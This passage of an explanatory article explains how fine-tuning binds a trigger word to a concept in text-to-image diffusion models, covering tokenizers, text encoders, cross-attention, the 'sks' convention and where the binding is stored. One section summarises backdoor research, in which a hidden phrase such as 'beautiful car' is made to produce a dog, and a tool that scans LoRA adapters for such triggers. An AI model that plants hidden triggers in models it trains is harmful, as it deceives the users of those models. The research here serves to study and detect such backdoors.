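# Trigger words in personalised text-to-image models: how fine-tuning binds a new concept to a token and how it disturbs existing ones

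## How a text-to-image model reads a prompt and learns from a few pictures

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time until an image remains. Stable Diffusion and FLUX are well-known model families whose weights anyone can download. They are trained on a vast number of captioned pictures and can draw dogs in general, but not one particular pet.

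Personalisation teaches a model to depict a specific subject, such as a user's pet. The user collects a few photographs of the pet, gives each a caption containing a chosen word, and fine-tunes the model by training it a little further on them. Afterwards, using the word in a prompt should produce the pet, so "a sks dog on a beach" should give an image of that dog on a beach even if none of the photographs show one. The chosen word is called the trigger word, though papers also call it an identifier, a pseudo-word or a modifier token. The same procedure works for a face, a cartoon character or a painter's style.

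Fine-tuning teaches the model a link, called the binding, between the trigger word and the look of the concept. The binding rarely stays confined to that word. After fine-tuning on photographs of one dog, a model may make every dog look like that one, or add the sofa from the photographs to every scene. The way these models process text explains much of this, so it helps to follow an ordinary prompt, "a dog on a beach", through the model before adding a trigger word.

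### From words to vectors

A program called a tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each word in "a dog on a beach" is common enough to have its own token. The tokenizer splits less common words into several tokens. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, give the example of "pelican", which becomes "pe", "lic" and "an".

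At this point, a token is only an index number. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) describes the next step as looking up that index in a table to find the token's embedding, a vector that the model learned during its original training. (The paper's method, Textual Inversion, teaches a new concept by learning one such vector and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.) Context does not affect the embeddings yet, so the two "a"s in the prompt have identical ones.

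The text encoder is a network that adds context by turning the embeddings into an equally long sequence of vectors, each of which also depends on other tokens. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL use the text half of CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared space (*oboro*, 2025). In Stable Diffusion, CLIP always works on 77 positions. A prompt fills them with a start token, the words, an end token and more end tokens as padding (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, *STEDiff*, 2026). For example, "A dog on a beach" becomes one start token, five words and 71 end tokens.

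CLIP's encoder is causal, so each position draws only on itself and the positions before it. The vector for "beach" can therefore carry information about the dog mentioned earlier, but not the reverse, and the end tokens can carry information about the whole sentence. When Zhang and colleagues generated pictures from the vector of a single end token, the results resembled those from the full prompt. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) points out that, oddly, Stable Diffusion uses all 77 vectors, even though CLIP's training concentrates on the end token's vector and shapes many of the others only indirectly. A trigger word near the start of a prompt can thus affect every vector that follows, including those for padding.

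T5, a language model from Google that serves as the main text encoder of FLUX.1, reads in both directions, so the vector for "dog" can take on some of the meaning of "beach" too. Kaplan and colleagues tested how often this happens in a version of FLUX.1. They encoded a whole prompt, replaced every vector except those of one word or expression with padding, and looked at what the model drew. Of 15,950 pairs of expressions, about 11% showed one influencing the other, and the influence ran forwards and backwards almost equally often (835 cases against 823). Ambiguous words were prone to misleading influence. In "a pool by a table", for example, the vector for "pool" produced a billiard table.

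Reading direction also seems to matter for quality. *DiT-Air* (2025) compares a causal version of CLIP with one that reads in both directions. They were about equally good at classifying and retrieving images, but the two-way version produced better pictures that matched the prompt more closely when used as an image model's encoder.

Text encoders have changed quickly. Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 join the outputs of two CLIP encoders and T5 into one sequence, whereas FLUX.1 takes its token vectors from T5 alone and uses CLIP only for a single summary vector (*Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, 2025). More recent models use large vision-language models, which handle both text and pictures. Black Forest Labs (2025) chose Mistral-3, with 24 billion parameters, for FLUX.2. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL is the encoder in Krea 2 (Lee, *Krea 2 Technical Report*,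 2026) and in Qwen-Image-2.0 (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026). Language models of this type normally predict each token from the ones before it, so they read in one direction, as CLIP does, and the order of words in a prompt still matters.

### From vectors to a picture

The image side of the model does not work on pixels. An autoencoder first compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and the diffusion model operates on that grid. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, introduced this design together with the mechanism that lets text steer it, cross-attention:

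$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the image, one for each position in the grid. Two learned matrices turn each token's text vector into a key and a value, which make up $K$ and $V$. At a position where a dog's ear is forming, for example, the layer multiplies the position's query with the key of every token and divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, to keep the numbers in a workable range. The softmax then turns the results into positive weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted average of all the values. If "dog" has most of the weight, the position receives mostly what "dog" contributes. A token's key therefore determines where in the image the token acts, while its value determines what it adds there.

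Because the weights add up to one, a token whose key matches nearly every query takes weight away from all the others. Even without fine-tuning, attention does not separate subjects perfectly. For the prompt "a man riding a bicycle and a woman walking a dog", Zhang and colleagues found that the regions for the different subjects overlapped, which did not happen when each half of the sentence was used alone.

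Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL place their cross-attention layers inside a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent and expands it again. Most newer models instead use a diffusion transformer of the kind that *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) introduced with Stable Diffusion 3. It puts text and image tokens into one sequence and runs a single attention operation, called joint attention, over all of them, with separate weights for each kind of token. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) writes the keys as $K=[K_t;K_v]$ and the values as $V=[V_t;V_v]$, with text and image placed end to end, and a query can come from either a text or an image token. In the Stable Diffusion 3 experiments, the transformer with joint attention clearly outperformed one with ordinary cross-attention.

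For trigger words, the important difference is that text and image now influence each other. A U-Net uses the text vectors from the encoder without changing them. In a joint-attention model, the text tokens also draw on the image, so their vectors change from block to block. Halfway through such a network, the vector for "dog" already depends on the half-formed picture. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) stresses this contrast. Some designs go further and share weights between text and image. *SeFi-Image* (2026) follows the layout of FLUX.2, which does this in the later blocks but keeps separate weights in the first ones. This makes it much harder to identify a single place in the network where a word is linked to its picture.

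### What the training rewards

Training consists of a guessing exercise. The procedure takes a picture with its caption, compresses the picture into a latent $z$, picks a random noise level $t$, and adds that much noise to get $z_t$. The network receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the encoded caption, and has to predict the noise. The loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the noise actually added, averaged over many pictures and noise levels:

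$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(y))\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $y$ is the caption and $c(y)$ is its encoding. To generate a picture, the model starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise that the network predicts. Many newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3, use a variant called flow matching, which mixes picture and noise along a straight line, $z_t=(1-t)z+t\epsilon$, and trains the network to predict the direction of that line, $\epsilon-z$, instead of the noise. The loss is still a squared error.

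Personalisation generally keeps this loss and changes only the data. Gal and colleagues use three to five pictures per concept. The captions follow a pattern such as "a photo of a sks dog". Here "dog" is the class noun, the ordinary word for the subject's category, and "sks" is a rare token of the kind that DreamBooth, a 2022 method, made popular.

The loss is computed over the whole latent, with no separate term for the subject. If every photograph shows the dog on the same green sofa, predicting the sofa lowers the loss just as predicting the dog does. The loss also has no term for the trigger word, so any change to the weights that makes these few pictures more likely under their captions lowers it, whether that change ties the dog's markings to "sks", to "dog", to "photo" or to no word at all.

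### Full fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

In full fine-tuning every weight of the image network may move. This gives the most freedom, and it leaves the user with a complete new copy of the model for each subject. The common alternative is a LoRA adapter. *LoRA* (2021) proposed the technique for language models, where it cut the number of trained parameters of GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

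$$W'=W+BA$$

For a matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, $B$ has 1,024 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 1,024 columns, where $r$ is the rank. At rank 8, the adapter has 8 × (1,024 + 1,024) = 16,384 trained numbers, 1/64 of the 1,048,576 in the full matrix. According to Black Forest Labs' developer guide, *FLUX.2 Klein Training*, a typical adapter takes up 10 to 200 megabytes and trains in one to three hours on a consumer graphics card, while full fine-tuning takes days to weeks.

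A small adapter can still affect prompts that do not contain the trigger word. For an input vector $x$, the adapted layer computes $Wx+B(Ax)$. The second term vanishes only if $Ax$ is zero or $B$ maps it to zero, and training on captions that all contain the trigger word does nothing to make this happen for other inputs. The adapter therefore changes the layer as a whole, and the trigger word matters only through the vectors it helps to produce. Adapters can also memorise a small training set despite their low rank, as Koh, Moon and colleagues (2026) note in *Let Triggers Control*.

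### How researchers score the result

A good result has both subject fidelity, meaning the generated pictures closely match the learned subject, and prompt fidelity, meaning they show everything else in the prompt. Both are usually scored by cosine similarity. A separate network turns each picture or prompt into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

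| Score | What it compares | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | generated picture and real photographs, as vectors from DINO, an image network trained without captions | subject fidelity |
| CLIP-I | the same pictures, as vectors from CLIP's image half | subject fidelity |
| CLIP-T | generated picture and the text of the prompt, both as CLIP vectors | prompt fidelity |

CLIP learned from captions, and two brown terriers may share a caption, so DINO tends to be a stricter test of whether two images show the same dog. CLIP-I and CLIP-T scores also fall on different scales, so a CLIP-T of 0.26 is not poor. *Unified Personalized Understanding, Generating and Editing* (2026) reports a CLIP-I of 0.791 as the best in its comparison and lists CLIP-T scores of 0.264 and 0.236 for two competing systems.

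Both subject scores can be misleading about trigger words because they are usually computed on the whole picture. A model that reproduces a training photograph, including the sofa, therefore scores very well, and only a drop in CLIP-T reveals the copying.

Scores from different papers cannot be compared directly, because they depend on the subjects, the prompts, the number of photographs and the base model (the model before fine-tuning). Koh and colleagues trained adapters for the same people and characters on several base models, using 50 pictures of each. For the esports player Faker, ordinary training gave a DINO score of 0.897 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and only 0.675 on FLUX, which on its own would suggest a much worse likeness on FLUX. But the likeness was better on FLUX by two other measures. The distance between generated and real faces, as measured by a face-recognition network, fell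 from 28.1 to 20.2, and GPT-4.1's rating for likeness rose from 6.98 to 8.44. Comparisons between methods are meaningful when one team runs them on the same base model with the same pictures, and even then a small gap in a single score is weak evidence.

### Where trigger words are still in use

Many image models now accept reference pictures alongside the prompt and need no training, and NVIDIA presented this feature of FLUX.2, which takes up to six references, as the end of extensive fine-tuning. Developers still support fine-tuning, however. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), released in October, takes up to ten reference pictures, but it also comes with a base version meant for fine-tuning and supported LoRA at launch. The company's guide for the earlier FLUX.2 Klein recommends adapters for artistic styles, recurring characters and things that the original training data barely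 covered, and full fine-tuning for specialised fields. It tells users to include the trigger word consistently in their captions, and Black Forest Labs uses "a photo of ohwx in a garden on a sunny day" as a sample prompt. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also reminds users of its FLUX.2 workflow to include their trigger word. Part of the appeal of adapters is that they are small files, which people keep one per subject and share through public collections, as *Not All Layers Are Created Equal* (2026) observes. References also add computation each time they are used. With six of them, 86% of the image tokens belong to the references, according to *Keep The Essentials* (2026), though the same paper gets more than a fourfold speed-up with larger sets by discarding most of those tokens. According to *Stencil* (2025), fine-tuning tends to give the strongest subject fidelity, but it requires heavy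 computation on large models and damages some of what the base model knew. That assessment predates the reference features of 2026 and may not hold against them. A reference is now the simpler choice for one picture of one object, while the case for a trigger word is strongest when the same character or style must appear in hundreds of pictures.

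## Choosing the word: rare, invented or already in use

A trigger word can be a vocabulary entry that rarely appears in captions, a new entry made for the purpose, or an ordinary word. The choice matters because most tokens already affect the picture before fine-tuning, and the new concept has to displace that effect or coexist with it.

Most later work follows the advice Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) gave in *DreamBooth*. They worked mainly with Imagen, a Google model that encodes prompts with T5-XXL, a large version of T5, and fine-tuned it on three to five photographs of each subject. To avoid describing every photograph in detail, they gave them all the same short caption, "a [identifier] [class noun]", where the identifier is the trigger word.

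In this template, the trigger word goes where an adjective would. *A Data Perspective on Enhanced Identity Preservation for Diffusion Personalization* (He, Cao et al., 2023) contrasts this with Textual Inversion, where the learned word is a noun that stands for the subject on its own. In "a sks backpack", "backpack" brings in what the model has learned about backpacks in general, and "sks" only has to add what distinguishes this particular one.

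### The case for a rare token

A word like "special" appears in many training captions, so the model already produces something in response to it, which researchers call the word's prior. Ruiz and colleagues generally found English words such as "unique" and "special" to be poor triggers, because training has to detach the word from its old meaning before attaching it to the subject. This can also affect other prompts that use the word. After "special" has been tied to one particular dog, a prompt for a special cake may no longer work as it did.

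A made-up string such as "xxy5syt00" can carry existing associations even though it means nothing to a person. The tokenizer has no entry for it and may split it into nine single-character tokens. Single characters are common entries, and the model already has strong priors for them. Ruiz and colleagues call this choice "hazardous" and often saw the same weaknesses as with ordinary words.

Ruiz and colleagues use a token that is in the vocabulary but was rare in training. The model has learned little about it, so there is little to displace, and the tokenizer keeps it whole because it has its own entry. They want the prior to be weak in both the text encoder and the diffusion network. A token may have a weak prior in only one of them. T5, for example, was trained on text without pictures, so it may have learned a word well even if that word hardly ever appeared in image captions.

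To find such tokens, they work backwards from the vocabulary. If $f$ is the tokenizer and $\hat{V}$ is the trigger word as typed, then $f(\hat{V})$ is the sequence of token numbers that the text encoder receives. A user would normally choose $\hat{V}$ and accept whatever numbers result. The lookup chooses the numbers first:

1. Take the entries numbered 5,000 to 10,000 in T5-XXL's vocabulary and keep those that stand for at most three characters, not counting spaces.
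2. Draw one to three of them at random, all with the same probability.
3. Decode them into text and use that text as the trigger word.

T5's vocabulary has about 32,000 entries, roughly ordered from frequent to infrequent, so the range leaves out the most common tokens but stops well short of the rarest. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2024) complain in *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* that, without published code, it is unclear how Ruiz and colleagues defined rarity or how well their selected tokens perform. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still teaches the rule in much the same form, including the warning that the tokenizer may split random characters into common letters.

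### How "sks" became the default

Google had not released its code, so most people met the method through *Dreambooth-Stable-Diffusion*, a version that the programmer XavierXiao wrote for Stable Diffusion. In the instructions, XavierXiao explains that the trigger should be a relatively rare token and that the original paper took one from T5-XXL's tokenizer, then adds, "For simplicity, here I just use a random word". That word, "sks", was written directly into the program, so anyone who wanted a different one had to edit a file.

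Zeng and colleagues report that Hugging Face, whose software library many researchers use for diffusion models, kept "sks" in its own widely adopted version, and they used it in their experiments for that reason. The stored prompt of *sks-rv*, a model that the user sEi uploaded to a public collection, is "a photo of sks rv". A tutorial from Keras, a machine-learning library, uses "a photo of sks dog" to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3. *Steering Generative Models for Accessibility* (2026) used "sks" to teach Stable Diffusion 1.5 a style of pictogram for easy-to-read texts, and the style stayed consistent across pictures.

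Copying "sks" from an older tutorial no longer follows the reasoning behind the choice, because the word may not be a rare single token in the new model. Rarity depends on the text encoder's vocabulary. A range of T5 token numbers can't be used to find rare tokens for the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stable Diffusion 3 uses both CLIP and T5 tokenizers, and one may keep a trigger word whole while the other splits it. The language models that serve as encoders in FLUX.2 and Krea 2 have other vocabularies again.

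Practice outside research is looser still. *What Lurks Within?* (2025), a study of how to detect which concepts a fine-tuned model has learned, collected the descriptions of 100,200 LoRA adapters from Civitai, a popular site for sharing them. Most listed no trigger word. Among those that did, "sks" recurred, as did "ohwx", which also appears in Black Forest Labs' sample prompt. For a smaller set of adapters for celebrities, cartoons, video games and films, *What Lurks Within?* reports that a large share of the trigger words were not valid English. Many also had low CLIP similarity to the pictures they produced, so the word often gave little clue to what the adapter would draw. This is consistent with the rare-token rule, which favours words with no meaning of their own. But if the person sharing an adapter does not write down such a trigger, other users have little chance of guessing it.

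### When the rare word already means something

"Sks" is a flawed choice of blank word because the SKS is a Soviet rifle from the 1940s. Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Consistency Optimization for Robust Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, reported that the word carries unwanted meaning. When they used ordinary DreamBooth training, one picture showed a dog surrounded by guns and another showed a toy monster holding a gun. They add that users had already found the same problem.

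Two pictures show that this can happen but not how often, and Lee and colleagues give no rate. A token's frequency does not measure how consistently it is used. If a word appears in few captions but most of them describe rifles, the model can learn a fairly clear link between the word and rifles. It would learn no such link for an equally rare word that appears in unrelated captions. A user can check for this before training by prompting the base model with the candidate word and looking at the images it generates.

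He and colleagues chose "olis" instead for their DreamBooth comparison, on the grounds that it is the least frequently used token in the model's vocabulary. This follows the original rule more literally than Ruiz and colleagues did, since their range stops well short of the rarest tokens. It probably lowers the risk of an unwanted meaning but cannot eliminate it, because it relies on the same kind of count. Lee and colleagues went further and replaced the rare word with a new vocabulary entry.

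### Reusing an entry or adding a new one

The difference between the two approaches lies in what training is allowed to change. Let $v$ be the embedding of the trigger word, $\theta$ the weights of the diffusion network, and $L$ the usual training loss. Textual Inversion adjusts only $v$, which belongs to a new vocabulary entry, and keeps the network at its original weights $\theta_0$. DreamBooth in its usual form takes an existing entry with a fixed embedding $v_0$ and adjusts the network:

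$$v_*=\arg\min_{v}L(v,\theta_0)\qquad\qquad\theta_*=\arg\min_{\theta}L(v_0,\theta)$$

When the trigger word is a new entry and the network is fixed, prompts without that word give exactly the same results as before, because nothing they use has changed. But everything about the subject has to fit into one vector. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* that such an embedding for Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes up around 30 kilobytes, against more than 5 gigabytes for a model fine-tuned with DreamBooth. According to Zeng and colleagues, a single token's embedding has trouble capturing a subject's finer details because the model's embedding space was not designed for that.

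On Stable Diffusion, Ruiz and colleagues measured a DINO score of 0.668 for DreamBooth and 0.569 for Textual Inversion, with CLIP-T at 0.305 and 0.255. They also asked 72 people to compare pictures from the two methods. For likeness to the subject, people preferred DreamBooth in 68% of comparisons and Textual Inversion in 22%, and were undecided in the rest. The DINO gap was smaller when He and colleagues ran both methods, with 0.682 for DreamBooth and 0.611 for Textual Inversion. These figures are not evidence that a rare token makes a better trigger than a new one, because DreamBooth can change a whole network while Textual Inversion can change only a single vector.

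Even a new vocabulary entry can start with a meaning, because its embedding needs initial values. Textual Inversion often copies the embedding of the class noun, so a word for a particular dog initially means "dog" and training moves it towards that dog. Lee and colleagues do the same. Their caption for a picture of a young otter includes "an <otter> on the top of wooden log", where the angle brackets mark a new entry that starts as a copy of "otter". This entry serves as both trigger word and class noun, which avoids the need for a separate trigger such as "sks", the name of a rifle, that could add rifles to the images.

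Zeng and colleagues combine the two approaches. They add a new entry, "<rare>", which starts from the embedding of the English word "rare" and serves as an adjective, as in "a photo of <rare> backpack". They first train only this embedding, stopping at a rough likeness after about 100 steps, where Textual Inversion normally takes 3,000 to 5,000. Then they freeze the embedding and fine-tune the diffusion network, which has less to learn because the embedding already roughly represents the subject. Their best results came after 200 or 400 steps of this second stage, against 400 to 800 for DreamBooth with "sks", and they scored higher than DreamBooth on every measure they used. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the new word, because their method also adds a training stage and leaves out DreamBooth's extra training on ordinary pictures of the class.

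### The class noun

There is much better evidence for the other half of DreamBooth's template, the class noun. Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned Imagen on five subjects, comparing captions that had the right class noun, a randomly chosen wrong one, or none.

| Class noun in the caption | DINO | CLIP-I |
|---|---|---|
| right | 0.744 | 0.853 |
| wrong | 0.454 | 0.728 |
| none | 0.303 | 0.607 |

The experiment is small, with five subjects and one base model, but the differences are very large. In the comparison with Textual Inversion, viewers showed a clear preference when the DINO gap was about 0.1, and here the right noun scores 0.29 higher than a wrong one. Different real photographs of the same subject score 0.774 across the full set of 30 subjects. The five subjects may have been fairly easy, as DreamBooth on Imagen averages 0.696 over all 30.

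When the caption called a backpack a "can", some of the generated backpacks came out cylindrical, because training on a few photographs was not enough to suppress what the model had already learned about cans. Ruiz and colleagues describe this as contention between the subject and the class prior. With the right noun, the prior helps. Four photographs of a cat from the front do not show its back, but the model has learned how cats look from behind and can combine that with the markings in the photographs. DreamBooth produced convincing views of a cat this way from angles that were missing from the training set.

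Using no noun is even worse than using a wrong one. Ruiz and colleagues report that the model then had difficulty learning the subject and sometimes produced pictures of something else. One plausible reason is that even a wrong noun such as "can" suggests a solid object of moderate size, whereas a rare token alone gives the model no such information. Since "sks" is supposed to contribute no meaning at first, another word is needed to specify what kind of thing the pictures show.

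The choice of noun also requires judgement, since a toy duck can be called a "toy" or a "duck toy". He and colleagues used the more specific names in training and found that vague ones also distort the scores. With vague class names, the real training photographs had a CLIP-T of 0.298, slightly below the 0.301 of pictures generated by DreamBooth, which would mean that the generated pictures fitted the description better than the real ones. With specific names, the photographs scored higher, as they should, at 0.311 against 0.306 for DreamBooth. These gaps are tiny, but gaps of that size can decide which of two methods ranks higher. He and colleagues did not test separately how much the more specific names improve the likeness.

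Relying on the class noun causes two problems. Every training caption that contains "dog" also trains the word "dog", which can gradually come to mean the one dog in the photographs. The model can also learn to associate the subject with the whole sentence. When He and colleagues reworded their test prompts but kept the trigger word, DreamBooth's pictures departed noticeably from the subject. They conclude that captions with a single fixed pattern can make the model overfit to sentence structure. They saw the same risk in their own method, which adds ordinary pictures with captions such as "a contoured orchid woven backpack on a rock". A model trained on these could learn that one adjective before the noun means the special backpack and three adjectives mean any other, so they dropped some of the adjectives at random during training. Their evidence on rewording consists of example pictures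 without scores, but it suggests that the trigger may include more than the word a user chose.

### Binding a concept to familiar words

Research on backdoors seems at first to contradict the idea that ordinary words make poor triggers. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model produce something its user does not expect. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues bound photographs of a Chow Chow to the phrase "beautiful car". Prompts with that phrase then produced the dog, while "beautiful", "car" and "dog" still worked normally when used separately.

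However, the phrase was familiar only to human readers. Huang and colleagues had added it to the vocabulary as a single new entry. Wu and colleagues explain that the tokenizer then treats the two words as one new word, whose embedding is quite distinct from those of its parts. Training did not have to detach "beautiful" from its old meaning, because the token for "beautiful" was not involved, so the result does not contradict Ruiz and colleagues. It shows that the spelling of a trigger word and the token behind it are separate choices, and that the old meaning belongs to the token. Ordinary users can therefore give a new entry a readable name without it inheriting the name's usual meaning, but a prompt that looks harmless can also contain a trigger.

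Huang and colleagues also bound subjects to existing tokens by fine-tuning the diffusion network, as DreamBooth does, with a class noun that did not fit, such as "car" for a dog. This was less reliable, and it damaged the model's ability to draw other things. They prompted ten such models for ordinary objects and used CLIP to check the images. When prompted for a car, the original model produced a recognisable one every time, but the altered models did so only 21% of the time on average. For fridges, the figure fell from 94% to 6%. In ten models that used a new entry and left the network unchanged, both figures were 99%.

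Their explanation resembles the one for the cylindrical backpacks. Training pulls the phrase towards the dog, while what the model has already learned about cars pulls it back, so the model sometimes draws a dog and sometimes a car. The experiment overstates the risk for a normal user, who would write "dog" in the caption of a dog. It also does not isolate the effect of familiar words, because the models with new entries and those with existing tokens were trained by different methods, and the second method changes the network that draws every picture. The trigger in the existing-token models was the literal text "[V]", which the tokenizer splits into "[", "V" and "]". Ruiz and colleagues had warned against this kind of character-by-character spelling, but it worked most of the time even with a mismatched noun.

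In a smaller test in the same paper, Huang and colleagues trained a new token to represent the look of one particular can. Alone or followed by "can", the token produced that can. Followed by "car", it produced cars with a similar surface texture. The token had captured an appearance that could transfer to other things, while the noun still determined what kind of object appeared.

### How well supported the rare-token rule is

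Ruiz and colleagues measured the effect of the class noun but not the trigger word. They support the rare-token rule with an argument and their own experience, in phrases such as "we generally find". None of the later studies trains the same subjects with a rare token, a common word and a new vocabulary entry with the rest of the method fixed. Lee and colleagues replaced "sks", but they also changed the captions and the training loss. He and colleagues used "olis" without comparing it with anything. Their DreamBooth models reached a DINO score of 0.682, close to the 0.668 that Ruiz and colleagues reported, but they had also changed the learning rate, the number of training steps and the extra pictures of the class.

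The closest thing to a direct comparison is in *What Lurks Within?*, which tested detectors on models with normal triggers and on models with "abnormal" triggers unrelated to the concept. Detection was generally easier with abnormal triggers. The accuracy of one detector, which searches for revealing prompts, rose from 75% to 82% on one group of models and from 77% to 83% on another. *What Lurks Within?* suggests that fine-tuned models memorise abnormal triggers more strongly, because even detectors that ignore the prompt did better. If so, this favours unusual words, although stronger memorisation can also mean that a model copies its training photographs. The tests measured how easily a detector could find the concept, not how good the pictures were.

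More recent work suggests that the choice of word also matters because training can bind a picture to related tokens as well as to the trigger itself. *TokenScanner* (2026) describes a tool that looks for backdoors in LoRA adapters by trying every token in the vocabulary. The tool found the triggers, but also tokens that nobody had chosen. When a trigger consisted of several tokens, most of them could produce the hidden picture on their own, and so could most of the tokens whose embeddings lay close to the trigger's, which were often similar in meaning or spelling.

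If ordinary personalisation behaves like the deliberately planted backdoors that *TokenScanner* examined, the neighbours of a trigger word matter as much as the word itself. Words close to "special", such as "unique" or "unusual", are likely to appear in prompts and could start to recall the subject as well. The neighbours of a rare fragment are more likely to be other fragments that nobody types. That would be a better argument for rare tokens than the one about unlearning an old meaning, although the effect may be weaker for a pet or a backpack than for a planted backdoor. The same behaviour would also be a reason to avoid triggers made of two or three tokens, which the original lookup allows, because each token adds another way for the concept to appear when the user didn't ask for it.

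## Where the link between word and concept is stored

Fine-tuning can store the link between a trigger word and a concept only in the parameters it changes. Depending on the method, these are the trigger word's embedding, all the weights of the image network, a few of its matrices, or a small adapter added to them. The location limits how much detail about the subject the link can hold and determines whether a prompt without the trigger word still produces the same picture as before.

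### One embedding in a frozen model

Textual Inversion trains only the new word's embedding $v$. Written out in full, the objective that Gal and colleagues use is

$$v_*=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_\theta(y))\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The text encoder $c_\theta$ and the denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$ stay fixed, although the error signal passes back through both to reach $v$. Training picks each caption $y$ at random from a list of neutral phrases, such as "A photo of" or "A rendition of", followed by the new word, so that $v$ does not depend on one particular phrasing.

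The binding is a single new embedding vector, but because CLIP's text encoder is causal, it also changes the keys and values of the words that follow and of the end tokens. *AlignIT* (2024) shows in attention maps that customisation methods disturb tokens other than the concept's own, and argues that keys and values should differ from the base model's only at the trigger word.

The end tokens, which pad the end of the prompt, may affect the picture most. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) reports that when the words of one prompt were combined with the end tokens of another, the pictures tended to match the prompt that supplied the end tokens. If the same holds for learned words, much of a trigger's effect reaches the picture through this padding.

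### All the weights of the image network

DreamBooth normally leaves the trigger's embedding unchanged and changes the network that processes it. Ruiz and colleagues got the closest likeness by fine-tuning every layer, including those that take in the text. In their comparison on Stable Diffusion, DreamBooth beat Textual Inversion on both subject and prompt fidelity, and viewers preferred it by a wider margin for prompt fidelity (81% to 12%) than for likeness. Three viewers judged each set of 25 pairs, and the majority choice counted.

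Textual Inversion does not follow the rest of the prompt better, even though it leaves everything the model knows about snow and beaches intact. A likely reason is that the learned embedding, which has to represent an entire subject, also alters the vectors for "snow" and "beach" when they come after it.

Newer models show the same ordering. In *V-Engram*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) taught Stable Diffusion 3.5 fifteen subjects and scored the results with DINOv2, a successor to DINO, comparing each generated picture with the photograph it most resembled. The untouched model scored 0.427, learned embeddings scored 0.492, and a DreamBooth-style LoRA adapter of rank 4 scored 0.808. Learning embeddings alone therefore produced about a sixth of the adapter's improvement. Each method learned all fifteen subjects in one training run, and a separate run for each subject might have helped the embeddings.

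### The matrices that read the text

If changing one vector is too little and changing every weight is costly, the obvious question is which weights do the work. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, fine-tuned all of Stable Diffusion's image network on pictures of a "moongate", a circular garden gate, and measured how far each layer had moved. For layer $l$ with weights $\theta_l$ before training and $\theta'_l$ after it, the measure is

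$$\Delta_l=\frac{\lVert\theta'_l-\theta_l\rVert}{\lVert\theta_l\rVert}$$

"Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion" averaged the change in weights during fine-tuning over three groups of layers: cross-attention, the self-attention that links image regions to each other, and everything else. The cross-attention layers changed clearly more than the other two groups, although they hold only 5% of the parameters. Fine-tuning on other subjects gave similar results.

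A large change in one part of the network does not prove that the subject is stored there, since a small change elsewhere could affect the picture more. Kumari and colleagues therefore also trained that part on its own. Text enters the image network only through the matrices that produce keys and values, so their method, Custom Diffusion, trains only these matrices and the embedding of a new token. The token is placed before the class noun, as in "photo of a V* dog", and its embedding is initialised from that of a rare token. The result takes up 75 megabytes instead of 3 gigabytes, and training took about six minutes on two A100 GPUs, compared with about an hour on four for DreamBooth.

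The table gives their scores for ten subjects, with 1,000 pictures per subject. Both columns show CLIP similarities, but the prompt column uses a different scale from CLIP-T.

| What training changes | Likeness to the photographs | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| one embedding (Textual Inversion) | 0.827 | 0.670 |
| the whole image network (DreamBooth) | 0.776 | 0.781 |
| the whole image network and a new token | 0.748 | 0.795 |
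| keys, values and a new token (Custom Diffusion) | 0.775 | 0.795 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they share the same captions and extra pictures. Changing only the keys and values worked as well as changing the full network. Viewers slightly preferred the smaller change, choosing it 55% of the time for its match with the prompt and 54% for likeness, each with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Cross-attention is therefore sufficient to hold a binding, though the binding may end up elsewhere when training can change every weight.

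The first two rows partly contradict Ruiz and colleagues. Textual Inversion is again much worse at following prompts, but here it has the highest likeness. Kumari and colleagues suspect that it overfits to the training pictures, which would raise a likeness score computed on the whole picture. Their viewers saw little difference in likeness between Textual Inversion and Custom Diffusion, choosing Custom Diffusion 52% of the time. The evidence that a single embedding follows prompts poorly is therefore stronger than the evidence that it captures likeness poorly, at least for the early Stable Diffusion models.

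### Keys or values

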